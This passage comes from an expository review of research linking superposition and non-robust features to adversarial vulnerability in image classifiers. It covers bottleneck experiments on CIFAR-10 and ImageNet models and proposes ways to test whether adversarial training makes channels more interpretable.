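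To change a label from truck to car, an attack can move $h$ along $w_{\text{car}}-w_{\text{truck}}$. This also changes the logit of every other class whose direction overlaps with that difference, so the overlaps predict which other classes the attack will affect. In an invented two-dimensional example, the class directions are (1, 0) for car, (0, 1) for truck, (0.71, −0.71) for ship and (0.71, 0.71) for bird. Moving along (1, −1) raises the ship logit by 1.42 and leaves the bird logit unchanged.

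In a simple artificial task, the attacks found by an optimizer closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Adding classes also increases the number of possible wrong answers, which may explain part of this fall.

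The prediction also worked for image classifiers. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted effect on each class with the effect of the actual pixel changes, leaving out the original and target classes. The correlation was 0.80 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.33 with a ten-dimensional one. Accuracy on ordinary images was 94.5% with two dimensions and 97.2% with ten, so the tighter bottleneck changed the structure of the attacks without greatly reducing accuracy.

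The overlap did not determine how easy the image classifiers were to fool, however. Stevinson and colleagues reported accuracy under attack for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, with each colour value changed by at most 2 steps out of 255:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
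| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Reducing the overlap between class directions in this layer from 0.61 to 0.12 barely changed accuracy under attack. As a share of the images that the network normally classifies correctly, that accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use the flat accuracy to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since wider bottlenecks did improve accuracy on blurred and noisy images. The flat accuracy is also evidence against superposition in this layer as the main cause of vulnerability, because reducing the overlap should then have made the network much more robust.

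Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, because the bottleneck affects only the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They note that an attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change, so removing one weakness may have little effect if others remain.

### Other reasons for vulnerability

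In an older explanation, which doesn't involve overlapping features, Ilyas and others proposed in 2019 that classifiers use patterns in images that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People may not notice these non-robust features, such as a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. In one experiment, as Gorton and Lewis describe it, Ilyas and others used an attack to alter each image towards a wrong label, then trained a network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The network still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the classes.

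Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition could also produce this result, because an attack would activate combinations of features that are useful for recognizing the target class. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out superposition, but non-robust features explain the result more directly. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that a feature's robustness depends partly on its direction. The same texture could be robust if its direction were at right angles to the directions that determine the label, and fragile if it overlapped with them.

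*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two explanations. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to represent. The paper tests this on artificial data in which the researchers choose which features are robust. The features that the networks dropped had more interference on average than those they kept, which fits both explanations.

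If this account is right, a drop in superposition after adversarial training doesn't show that superposition made the original network vulnerable. The network might have become more robust because it stopped using fragile patterns, with less overlap as a side effect. The result for ResNet-18 on ImageNet is compatible with both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers would have to change how much a network's features overlap without changing the features themselves, which nobody has yet done in a real classifier.

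Small changes can also add up without any overlap between features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a detector for a single feature reads all of them with weights of average size 0.01. Changing each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the detector's sum increases it by about 12. Goodfellow and others proposed an explanation of this kind in 2015, based on the nearly linear behaviour of networks. The toy models can't test it because their inputs are already features.

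None of these experiments counted polysemantic channels before and after adversarial training. Elhage and colleagues expected that robust networks might be easier to interpret, but Bereska and colleagues point out that having fewer features can't explain such a benefit in networks that gain features. The ResNet-18 networks that Gorton and Lewis used would suit a direct test. Researchers could fit formulas to their channels, as Mu and Andreas did, and have people judge the formulas without knowing which network each came from. A lower share of mixed channels in the robust networks would show that adversarial training makes channels purer, though it could do so by removing fragile patterns as well as by reducing overlap.
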